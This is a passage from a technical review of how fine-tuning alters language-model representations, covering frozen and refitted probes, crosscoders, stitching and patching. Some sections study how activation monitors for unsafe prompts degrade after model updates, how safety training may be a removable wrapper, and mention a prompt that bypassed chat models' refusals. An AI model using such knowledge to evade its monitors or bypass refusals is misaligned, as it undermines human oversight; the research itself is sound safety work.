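This distance has an unbiased estimator because it is a sum of averages, not a ratio. Xiong and colleagues show that the estimator's error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. However, the distance is not normalised, so a checkpoint whose activations had only doubled in size would count as different.

A simpler safeguard, which works with any similarity measure, is to shuffle the pairing between the two sets of activations many times and use the resulting scores to set the zero point (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). If a study searches all pairs of layers and reports the best match, each shuffled run has to do the same, because the maximum of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Several reports that large models converge on similar representations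 relied on uncorrected scores, and most of the convergence measured by CKA disappeared after this correction.

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all. Representations from two checkpoints of one model nearly always are, so scores above the shuffled ones are little help in judging how much training changed them. Judging that requires a different reference, such as how much the directions for unrelated properties moved.

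### What a 30° rotation costs

Suppose the activations for the two classes form round clouds of equal size, with spread σ in every direction and centres *d*′σ apart. The best linear probe measures along the line that joins the centres. Training then turns that line by an angle θ, but the frozen probe still measures along the old one. Projected onto the old line, the centres are only *d*′σ cos θ apart. The noise is the same in every direction, so the spread of the scores is still σ, and

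$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = d' \cos\theta.$$

For a rotation of 30°, cos θ is 0.87, so a *d*′ of 2.0 becomes 1.73. By the formula AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2), the frozen probe's AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89, while a refitted probe would still reach 0.92. The frozen probe's AUC falls quickly at larger angles, to 0.76 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°.

Real activations do not form round clouds, so the angle by which a concept's direction turns can be a poor guide to how well a frozen probe still separates the classes. Suppose the class averages differ along (1, 0), but the noise is much larger along the diagonal (1, 1) than across it. The best probe avoids most of the noise by measuring along (1, −1), at 45° to the concept's direction. If the concept's direction then turns 30° towards the noisy diagonal and the noise stays the same, the frozen probe keeps cos 75° / cos 45°, or 37%, of the class separation. The same 30°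 turn the other way increases the separation by 37%.

### Probes for unsafe prompts in distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos tested this on four base models and two successors of each. One successor was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. The other was the instruction-tuned chat model from the base model's own developer. Tsatsos fitted and scored the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 unsafe prompts that share their alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?". Each probe was scored only on types of prompt that had not been used to fit it or to choose the layer.

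| Base model | Probe's AUC on the base | Successor | Rotation | Frozen probe's AUC | Refitted probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
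| | | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation between the two. These changes were measured on few prompts. For one distilled model, the 95% interval includes an AUC loss as large as 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

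The refitted probes beat the frozen probe in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033 AUC. The comparison with the base model hides most of this gap, because both kinds of post-training made unsafe prompts slightly easier to separate, which offset most of what the frozen probe lost by being out of date. Measured in *d*′ (converted from AUC), the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% that cos θ predicts. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was in directions to which the probe gives no weight. For the instruction-tuned models, cos θ sometimes underestimated and sometimes overestimated how much separation the frozen probes kept.

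To find out whether 30° to 35° is a lot, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels that have nothing to do with safety. For 35 of them, the label was whether a prompt belongs to an arbitrary half of the eight prompt groups. The other three labels were whether a prompt begins with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median. Distillation turned these directions about as much as the safety direction. The safety direction turned slightly more than the directions for all 35 arbitrary splits in three of the models, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for length turned more than the safety direction in every model. So distillation seems to have moved everything, and there is no sign that it did anything special to the representation of safety.

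Tsatsos then tested the probes on separating 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 harmless ones in OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that sound harmful. The frozen probes again transferred, with AUC changes of −0.015 to +0.053, but they were weaker even on the base models, where they scored between 0.67 and 0.84. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.64, and the probes' lead over it was mostly smaller than on XSTest. At least some of what survived post-training may therefore be a representation of alarming language rather than harm.

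The thresholds did not transfer as well as the rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried checkpoints that other researchers had trained from these base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were nearly identical to those of the base models, with an average cosine of at least 0.9998 for the same prompt, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Since these models had hardly changed, this is not evidence that probes keep working after reinforcement learning in general.

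Instruction tuning also preserved some very different representations. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three base models for numbers that chat models usually refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ. They fitted linear probes to predict each base model's answers from its activations on the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by a name. They then applied the probes unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when a special prompt bypassed their refusals.

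For many attributes of countries and occupations, the frozen probes did about as well as probes refitted on the instruction-tuned models. They did much worse in several cases, especially for political figures and invented personal names. These failures are hard to interpret because in many of them the refitted probe also did badly, so there was little to transfer. The frozen probes were also fitted to one model's answers and tested against another's, so they would also fail if the answers had changed but the representation had not.

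### When frozen probes fail

Losses were much larger in other experiments. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for four properties on two chat models and then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguish dangerous requests from similar safe ones were the most robust.

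Nobody has directly tested why Duan's probes fared worse than Tsatsos's. The choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain the difference. When Tsatsos classified prompts by their position along the old safety direction, the largest loss at any layer of any successor was 0.030. But Duan read the activation at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. The model begins its answer right after the last token, so fine-tuning may alter activations more there. Another possible reason is that two of Duan's seven kinds of fine-tuning trained the models specifically to remove personal information.

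The concepts had mostly not disappeared. In the 42 cases where Duan refitted the probe on the updated model, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired frozen probes without using any labels, by running unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints and fitting a linear map *A* from the new activations to the old. The old probe's weights *w* then give the score

$$w \cdot (A\,h_{\text{new}}) = (A^{\top} w) \cdot h_{\text{new}}.$$

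The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new activations. If it separates the classes, the concept is still linearly decodable, and showing this required no new labels. The method worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the loss or brought the AUC above 0.70. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts failed.

The map also gives some idea of how the representation changed. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes were close to chance. A linear map with a shift fully restored their accuracy in all nine cases. A map that could only rotate the activations recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the activations in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions. "Rotation"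 is therefore an imprecise name for how training changes representations. CKA ignores rotations, shifts and uniform scaling but not uneven stretching, so it can register changes that don't reduce a refitted probe's accuracy.

In some cases the refitted probe's accuracy also falls. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on programming problems. Their prompts assigned tasks to several entities, and the probe had to identify the task of one of them. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, and a refitted probe's fell from 86.4% to 79.2%. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing about half of the frozen probe's loss to lost information and the rest to movement of the representation, because the two scores do not separate these effects. For example, the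 information may have survived in a form that a linear probe misses. The refitted probe's decline is also less certain than the frozen probe's, since elsewhere in the paper they report no detectable trend for refitted probes on the same run.

A large angle, a low CKA or a failed frozen probe is evidence that the geometry has changed, but in most of these experiments a new linear probe could still read the concept about as well as before. The network's later layers may also have adapted to the new geometry, since training usually changes them at the same time, but none of the four measurements can test whether they have.

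## Does fine-tuning leave earlier representations in place?

Studies of other models and tasks mostly find that existing concepts stay linearly decodable after fine-tuning, but some find that fine-tuning changes which inputs activate them. The first evidence came from BERT and similar models. In 2020 Merchant and colleagues tracked BERT's activations during fine-tuning and found that the upper layers changed most. In the same year Mosbach and colleagues probed BERT-type models for linguistic properties before and after fine-tuning. Probing accuracy seldom improved, so the models' gains on their new tasks rarely came from those properties becoming easier to decode.

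Later work complicated both results. Durrani and colleagues found in 2021 that linguistic knowledge was spread across the layers of three pretrained transformers but was concentrated in the lower layers after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not left everything in the upper layers in place. The upper layers may change more simply because they are closest to the output and receive the largest weight updates.

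### Why later layers change most

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested that explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including a Mamba and a recurrent network. Billa recorded activations on the same 290 inputs before and after each run, at seven depths, and compared them with CKA and with Procrustes distance. The latter centres both sets of activations, scales them to the same overall size, and rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible:

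$$\Delta = \min_R \|X - YR\|_F$$

Billa then fitted a line to each run's distances at the seven depths. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs, so change almost always grew towards the output.

For five of the models Billa repeated the training with a control. After every update, it rescaled each layer's change to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, without altering its direction. If larger updates were the whole reason for the slope, the slope should vanish. Sometimes it did:

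| Model | Fine-tuning objective | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | fill in hidden words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium | predict the next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | tell texts apart (SimCSE) | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | predict the next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |

In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, where each layer's attention runs before its MLP, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases. In Pythia and CodeGen, where the two run in parallel, it stayed clearly positive in only 2 of 8. That difference may not hold for larger models, since Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.265 on next-token prediction even with equal updates.

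So the change in later layers is partly an artefact of update size, and how much depends on the model and the task. The control also doesn't remove the effect of layer order. Changing an early layer's weights alters the input to every layer above it, so later activations accumulate changes from below even when all the updates are equal. None of Billa's runs used instruction tuning or preference training.

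### The wrapper hypothesis

A depth profile shows how much the activations changed, but not what happened to any particular ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) considered whether fine-tuning deletes an ability, strengthens a competing one, or adds a small transformation on top of the original ability. They usually found such a transformation, which they called a wrapper.

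They define a model as having a capability if, on the inputs that call for it, a linear readout at some layer gives the right result. If the pretrained model computes a function *c* and fine-tuning adds a wrapper *w*, the fine-tuned model outputs *w*(*c*(*x*)). In this report's terms, fine-tuning then changes the readout but leaves the representation in place.

In one task, they built a transformer that counts one letter in a string, say "a", and fine-tuned it to count another, say "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, the second count always exceeded the first by a fixed amount, say 3. For a string with two a's and five b's, the model can count the a's as before and add 3. This gives the right answer on all of that data, but for a string with four a's and four b's it gives 7. Removing the wrapper brings back the original count.

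Jain and colleagues built some of these transformers directly from a program, so they knew exactly which computation the weights performed, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. They report three kinds of evidence for wrappers. Deleting a few weights or neurons could make a fine-tuned model use its old capability again, a linear probe could still recover the answers the pretrained model would have given, and a few steps of training on the original data were enough to restore a capability that seemed lost. They also found support for wrappers in language models trained on simple children's stories. If safety training is a wrapper, someone could remove it by accident while fine-tuning the model for an unrelated purpose.

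The evidence is good for these tasks, but it may not extend further. The definition of a capability allows a readout from any layer and in any direction, so a concept's representation could change a lot and still count as intact. Quick relearning also suggests that something useful survived, but it doesn't show that the representation stayed the same. A wrapper is an easy solution in the counting task, since the new task requires only one addition to the old ability. Jain and colleagues also restricted their claim to fine-tuning with a learning rate well below that of pretraining. Long fine-tuning may have other effects.

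Zhou and colleagues proposed the related superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Because the hypothesis is about where knowledge comes from, it could be true even if post-training rearranged the activations at every layer. Evidence for it therefore does not necessarily show that fine-tuning leaves earlier representations in place.

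Two studies from 2024 examined mechanisms in real language models. Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where a text has put each object, and concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced the mechanism the base model already used. Lee and colleagues studied preference training that made GPT-2 less toxic. The weights that promote toxic words remained, but the activations had shifted so that they triggered these weights less. The harmful ability survived, but the change came before it in the computation, not after it, so this isn't quite a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' sense.

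There is some evidence that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues still considered it inconclusive in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They noted that much of the earlier work had used ad hoc techniques on a single circuit or had studied toy models.

### Concepts that were there before training

Some of the clearest recent evidence for preservation comes from networks that process images. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on simple diagrams of five nodes joined by arrows. The model named a node's colour correctly 95.5% of the time but an arrow's direction only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on the image positions also stayed near chance for the arrow's direction, but probe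 accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the two nodes.

Yoshida and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 4,900 diagram questions using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. In one version they trained only the language model, and in the other they also trained the vision encoder, which processes the image first.

| Question | Before (%) | Language model trained (%) | Both parts trained (%) |
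|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does the arrow point? | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| How many arrows leave node A? | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Is there a path from A to B? | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

The answers improved after fine-tuning, but the pattern of probe accuracy across layers and positions hardly changed. In the version with a frozen vision encoder, any improvement had to come from the language model. If we treat the encoder's output as the representation and the language model as the readout, the experiment's design guaranteed that only the readout would change. It is more informative that linear decodability also stayed much the same inside the language model, where the weights did change.

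Yoshida and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use information it already had. They also point out that a linear probe could miss changes in nonlinear encodings. They compared overall patterns, so they could have overlooked a modest gain at the few positions that matter for the answer. Their explanation fits the question about paths least well, because most of the improvement came only when the vision encoder was trained too. That question may have required a better representation of the image.

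Another image network still represented gorillas' sex after fine-tuning, but the direction representing it seems to have changed. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning it to recognise individual gorillas. The training moved photographs of the same gorilla closer together in activation space and those of different gorillas further apart, without using sex as a label. Yet a linear probe on the fine-tuned network could tell males from females with an AUC of up to 0.91, on gorillas that neither the probe nor the network had seen in training.

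Probes did about as well on the pretrained network as on the fine-tuned one, so their accuracy doesn't show that the network learned the concept in order to recognise individuals. But the probe's direction changed with fine-tuning. The cosine between the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks' probes was about 0.95 in the first layer and fell to 0.25 in the last, an angle of about 76°.

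As with Tsatsos's probes for unsafe prompts, the angle between two fitted probes can exaggerate how far a concept has moved. Nolting and colleagues therefore tried each network's probes on the other network's activations. The probes transferred well through most of the layers, but not near the output. So the low cosine in the last layers probably reflects a real change in geometry, while its fall in the middle layers had little effect on how well a frozen probe worked. The test set contained only 21 adult gorillas, which limits the precision of these scores.

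Nolting and colleagues also steered the fine-tuned network along its sex direction. This switched the network's match from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex in 24% of cases, compared with under 4% for random directions. So the direction can affect how the fine-tuned network matches gorillas. The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned network depends on this direction more than the pretrained network would have.

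### Comparing models feature by feature

A probe can find changes only in concepts for which somebody has labels. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation *h* from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$z = \sigma(Wh + b), \qquad h \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j + c.$$

The function σ sets most of the *z*_j to zero. Each *j* labels a feature, with a fixed direction *d*_j and a strength *z*_j that depends on the input. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. To study fine-tuning, they can fit a dictionary to the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, much like a frozen probe with thousands of outputs.

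*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared the activations and features of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model, before and after fine-tuning it separately on four tasks. The activations seemed to change very little, as their average cosine similarity with the originals never fell below 0.960. The features changed far more. After training on MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for the activations but 0.557 for the feature strengths. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

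These numbers are easier to reconcile than they look. If two activations of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one:

$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28.$$

That leaves room for a substantial change. The dictionary can also magnify small changes, because it sets a feature's strength to 0 when the input's score for that feature falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop in score from 1.05 to 0.95 reduces the feature's strength from 1.05 to 0. A feature cosine of 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning rewrote almost half of the representation. To judge the size of the change, one would want to know how much random changes of the same length disturb the features. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the results concern a second round of post-training.

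A dictionary from the original model can remain useful after fine-tuning, even if different features become active. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Drift* that dictionaries fitted to base models reconstruct the activations of base and chat models comparably well, but that the features activate on different inputs. Some base-model features come to activate on harmful instructions in the chat model, and interventions confirmed that these features mediate refusal. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than adding new ones. Ward and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposed a direction already present in the base model.

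Feature drift changes more than the readout. If a harmful request activates a feature after fine-tuning that it did not activate before, the activation *h* for that request is different. The model therefore represents the request differently, even though the dictionary of directions has stayed the same.

### Finding features that only one model has

A dictionary fitted to the base model is poorly suited to finding features that exist only in its successor. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2024, fit one dictionary to both models at once. Each feature has a single strength *z*_j per input but two directions, one for each model:

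$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a feature contributes nothing to the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink to length zero. Researchers measure this with

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right),$$

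which is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 for one equally strong in both. Early crosscoders found a distinct group of features near 1, which looked like concepts that chat training had created.

Minder and colleagues showed that most of these were artefacts. To keep the number of active features small, the original method adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to

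$$\sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

This penalty can make a feature look absent from the base model even though the concept is there. Suppose an input contains a concept that has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the dictionary gives the concept strength *s* where the true strength is *a*, the loss is (*a* − *s*)² + λ*s*. With λ = 0.8, the loss is lowest at *s* = 0.6 for the chat model and at *s* = 0 for the base model, where the penalty outweighs any gain in accuracy. The feature gets a Δ_norm of 1, as if it were new, though the concept is almost a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

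The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared concept with a different feature for each model. This penalty is the same for two such features as for a single feature with two directions, so training does not favour the shared feature. The pair then looks like one concept that disappeared and another that appeared.

Minder and colleagues check a suspicious feature by asking how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple β that fits best:

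$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\| \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\|^2.$$

They calculate β for the chat model in the same way and take the ratio β^base/β^chat. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. In the example it would be 0.3, provided nothing else in the base model's activations lies along that direction. To separate the two artefacts, they repeat the calculation on the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and on the part it misses. A concept lost to shrinkage is in the part the crosscoder misses, and a decoupled one is in the reconstruction.

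On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original method labelled 3,176 features as found only in the chat model, but most failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on length and instead keeps only the most active features in each batch of inputs, setting the others to zero. This version found fewer apparently new features, but far more of them passed. They included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal, and accounted for part of the difference between the two models' predictions.

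Chat training therefore seems to add something, which counts against the strongest claim that fine-tuning only recombines what is already there. But the test checks for the chat model's direction in the base model, so the ratio can be near 0 even if the base model represents the same concept along a different direction. A feature that passes has a new direction but may not carry new information. One way to find out would be to fit a probe on the base model's activations to predict when the chat model's feature is active.

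### When the existing representation doesn't suit the task

A wrapper works only if the network already represents what the new task needs. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared as a code number, so the models had to learn the cities' locations from the statements. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

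Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Most models did well on new questions like those in the fine-tuning data (median accuracy 0.89), including many that failed the mixed test.

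The models that generalised poorly had fitted the task by reshaping their representations. Yang and Park showed this by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty that limited how fast the activations at layer 5 could change. Models with a suitable representation could still learn the task. The others could no longer fit even the kind of question they were fine-tuned on, and accuracy on those questions now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86. Under ordinary fine-tuning, models whose weights changed less also tended to generalise better (the correlation between weight change and generalisation was −0.40). Whether fine-tuning preserves a representation thus depends partly on chance in pretraining, and fine-tuning may overwrite a representation that doesn't suit the task.

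To test whether the representation was the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the layer-5 activations of a good one. Their accuracy on the mixed test rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy the good model's output probabilities instead made the outputs more alike but left accuracy at 0.07. On questions that require combining two facts, copying a good model's activations also raised Pythia-160M's accuracy, from 0.222 to 0.403. Keeping the model's activations at the same layer close to their own earlier values raised it only to 0.256.

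Predicting the outcome of fine-tuning from the pretrained model alone was harder. A linear probe applied before any fine-tuning placed 7 of the 15 models that generalised best in the top tenth of its ranking, where chance would have put one or two. So the pretrained representation strongly influences what fine-tuning achieves, but nobody has found which of its properties is responsible.

Differences from pretraining can also stay hidden through one stage of post-training and emerge in the next. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a language model that differ in the last part of their pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the versions refused harmful requests at similar rates. After the same preference training, their refusal rates diverged, and the *F* statistic for differences between versions rose from 3.3 to 16.4. The versions may already have differed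 slightly after supervised fine-tuning, because an *F* of 3.3 with three runs of each version is just significant at the 5% level. Refusal rates measure behaviour, so they don't show where in the network the hidden differences were.

### Refusal after different kinds of training

If safety training added the same thin wrapper to every model, the mechanism of refusal should be much the same however a model learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: on example answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (a method called ORPO). They compared the models' refusal directions, which run from harmless prompts to harmful ones.

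All three methods turned this direction away from the base model's and from each other's. In every model, training with reasoning gave the direction least like the other two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the components behind refusal also differed between methods. After training on example answers, patching found the strongest effect in a single attention head at layer 30, which worked against refusal (−0.33 on a normalised scale). After training with reasoning, the strongest effect was in the MLP at layer 31, which promoted refusal (+0.90). After ORPO, the effect was spread over many MLPs. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated after all three methods.

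Some of these differences may have causes other than the training method. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts, while the other methods had 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same random seed throughout, so their results don't show how much two runs of one method would differ. For Gemma-2-9B, the ranking of components was unstable when they resampled the prompts, with correlations of 0.45 for training on example answers and 0.39 for ORPO.

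Even if the differences are real, they are evidence only against the idea that every training method adds the same wrapper. The three methods could have built different mechanisms on top of one unchanged representation of harm. In all three models, the largest patching effects were in late layers, as we would expect if this had happened. The refusal direction can't show whether the representation of harm changed, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in making the model refuse. If the direction changes, the cause may be a change in the representation of harm or in how the model prepares to refuse.

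## Where in the network does a changed answer arise?

Probes, directions and similarity scores can show that training altered a network's activations, but not that this alteration changed its answers. To test that, researchers combine parts of two checkpoints and check which checkpoint's answers the hybrid's answers resemble. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. Activation patching between checkpoints copies activations at chosen prompt positions from one checkpoint into a run of the other. Both methods use the network's own later layers instead of a probe, which could learn the concept by itself.

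### Joining the halves of two checkpoints

Cut both checkpoints after the same layer. Each has a lower part *f* and an upper part *g*, so there are two possible hybrids:

$$g_{\text{new}}(f_{\text{old}}(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_{\text{old}}(f_{\text{new}}(x)).$$

The hybrid on the left runs the input through the old checkpoint's lower layers, then passes the residual stream at every position, unchanged, into the new checkpoint's next layer and through the rest of its layers. The Paris example illustrates the expected results. The table shows how many of the four statements each combination classifies correctly.

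| Lower part | Upper part | Only the readout changed | Only the representation changed | Quarter turn that the readout undoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| old | new | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| new | old | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| new | new | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The new upper part is enough to produce the new answers if only the readout changed, and the new lower part is enough if only the representation changed. With the quarter turn, both parents are always right, but both hybrids do no better than guessing, because each upper part works only on activations in its own parent's orientation. A hybrid can therefore do worse than either parent even though no information has been lost.

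Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, avoided this problem by training a small connecting layer *s* at the joint. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the idea into a general comparison of networks. They look for the connector, from a simple family *S* such as linear maps, that gives the lowest loss:

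$$\min_{s \in S}\; \text{Loss}\big(g_A(s(f_B(x)))\big).$$

The stitching penalty is this loss minus network *A*'s ordinary loss. Unlike CKA, the penalty ignores differences that don't affect the task. If *B*'s activations had a thousand extra coordinates of random noise, CKA would fall, but the connector could discard the noise.

A trained connector shares a problem with strong probes, since it may do part of the computation itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching in an untrained lower part, which greatly raised the error. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could reach high accuracy even when the lower part came from a much later layer than the one it replaced. They suspect that the connector had found other activations that happened to work. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable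 Information* adds that stitching must succeed in both directions before two networks can be called functionally similar.

Two checkpoints of one model share their starting weights, and researchers usually stitch them without a connector. But without one, a harmless recoding, like the quarter turn, looks like a real change.

### When the two halves changed together

A hybrid's score can also depend on how well its halves fit each other. Let *Y* be the score of a combination, with the lower part named first. The total effect of training then splits into three terms:

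$$Y_{\text{new,new}} - Y_{\text{old,old}} = (Y_{\text{new,old}} - Y_{\text{old,old}}) + (Y_{\text{old,new}} - Y_{\text{old,old}}) + C.$$

The terms in brackets are the effects of replacing the lower part alone and the upper part alone. *C* is the interaction, which can't be attributed to either part alone. For the quarter turn, the equation is 0 = −2 − 2 + 4.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured *C* in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, splitting each model into lower and upper layers at about 60% of its depth. Zhou ran both models on a prompt until their next-token predictions first differed, then scored each combination of lower and upper layers by how much higher its logit (raw score) was for the tuned model's token than for the base model's. Replacing the base model's upper layers with the tuned ones raised this score by 0.76 logits when the lower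 layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. *C* is the difference, 1.68. The tuned upper layers therefore raised the score less than a third as much with the base model's lower layers as with their own.

A single global rotation does not explain this. When Zhou rotated one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, the interaction hardly changed (1.609 before, 1.615 after). However, measuring at the first disagreement favours finding a large interaction. At randomly chosen later disagreements, it was 56% as large.

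Results differed for other kinds of fine-tuning. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the fine-tuned upper layers added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's activations and 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's own. The readout account fits this result well, at least at that cut.

Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses in formats such as JSON or reversed text. In each pair, one model received the format request in ordinary words and the other received it as an invented code such as "::DAX::". The interaction was higher with the code, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou tentatively suggests that a base model already interprets the ordinary request in its lower layers, while a new code needs new processing there. The absolute values varied a lot (with the code, two of the three Llama runs still had a negative *C*), so only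 the difference within each pair is informative. That difference shows that two models can learn the same answers through different combinations of changes.

### Exchanging activations at chosen positions

Stitching replaces the activations at every position, so it can't show whether the important change is in the text that the model is judging or in the question about that text. Patching between checkpoints can. One runs the donor checkpoint on a prompt and saves its residual stream after layer *k*. One then runs the recipient on the same prompt, overwrites its activations after layer *k* at the chosen positions, and lets it finish. Patching every position is the same as stitching at layer *k*. A convenient summary is the share of the difference between the checkpoints that the patch transfers:

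$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}.$$

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to find out why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic had made it better at tracking which box holds which object (82% correct, up from 66%). They copied the activations of the attention heads responsible for the task from the fine-tuned models into the base model, and its answers improved. The rest of the base model could evidently use the better activations without being fine-tuned itself.

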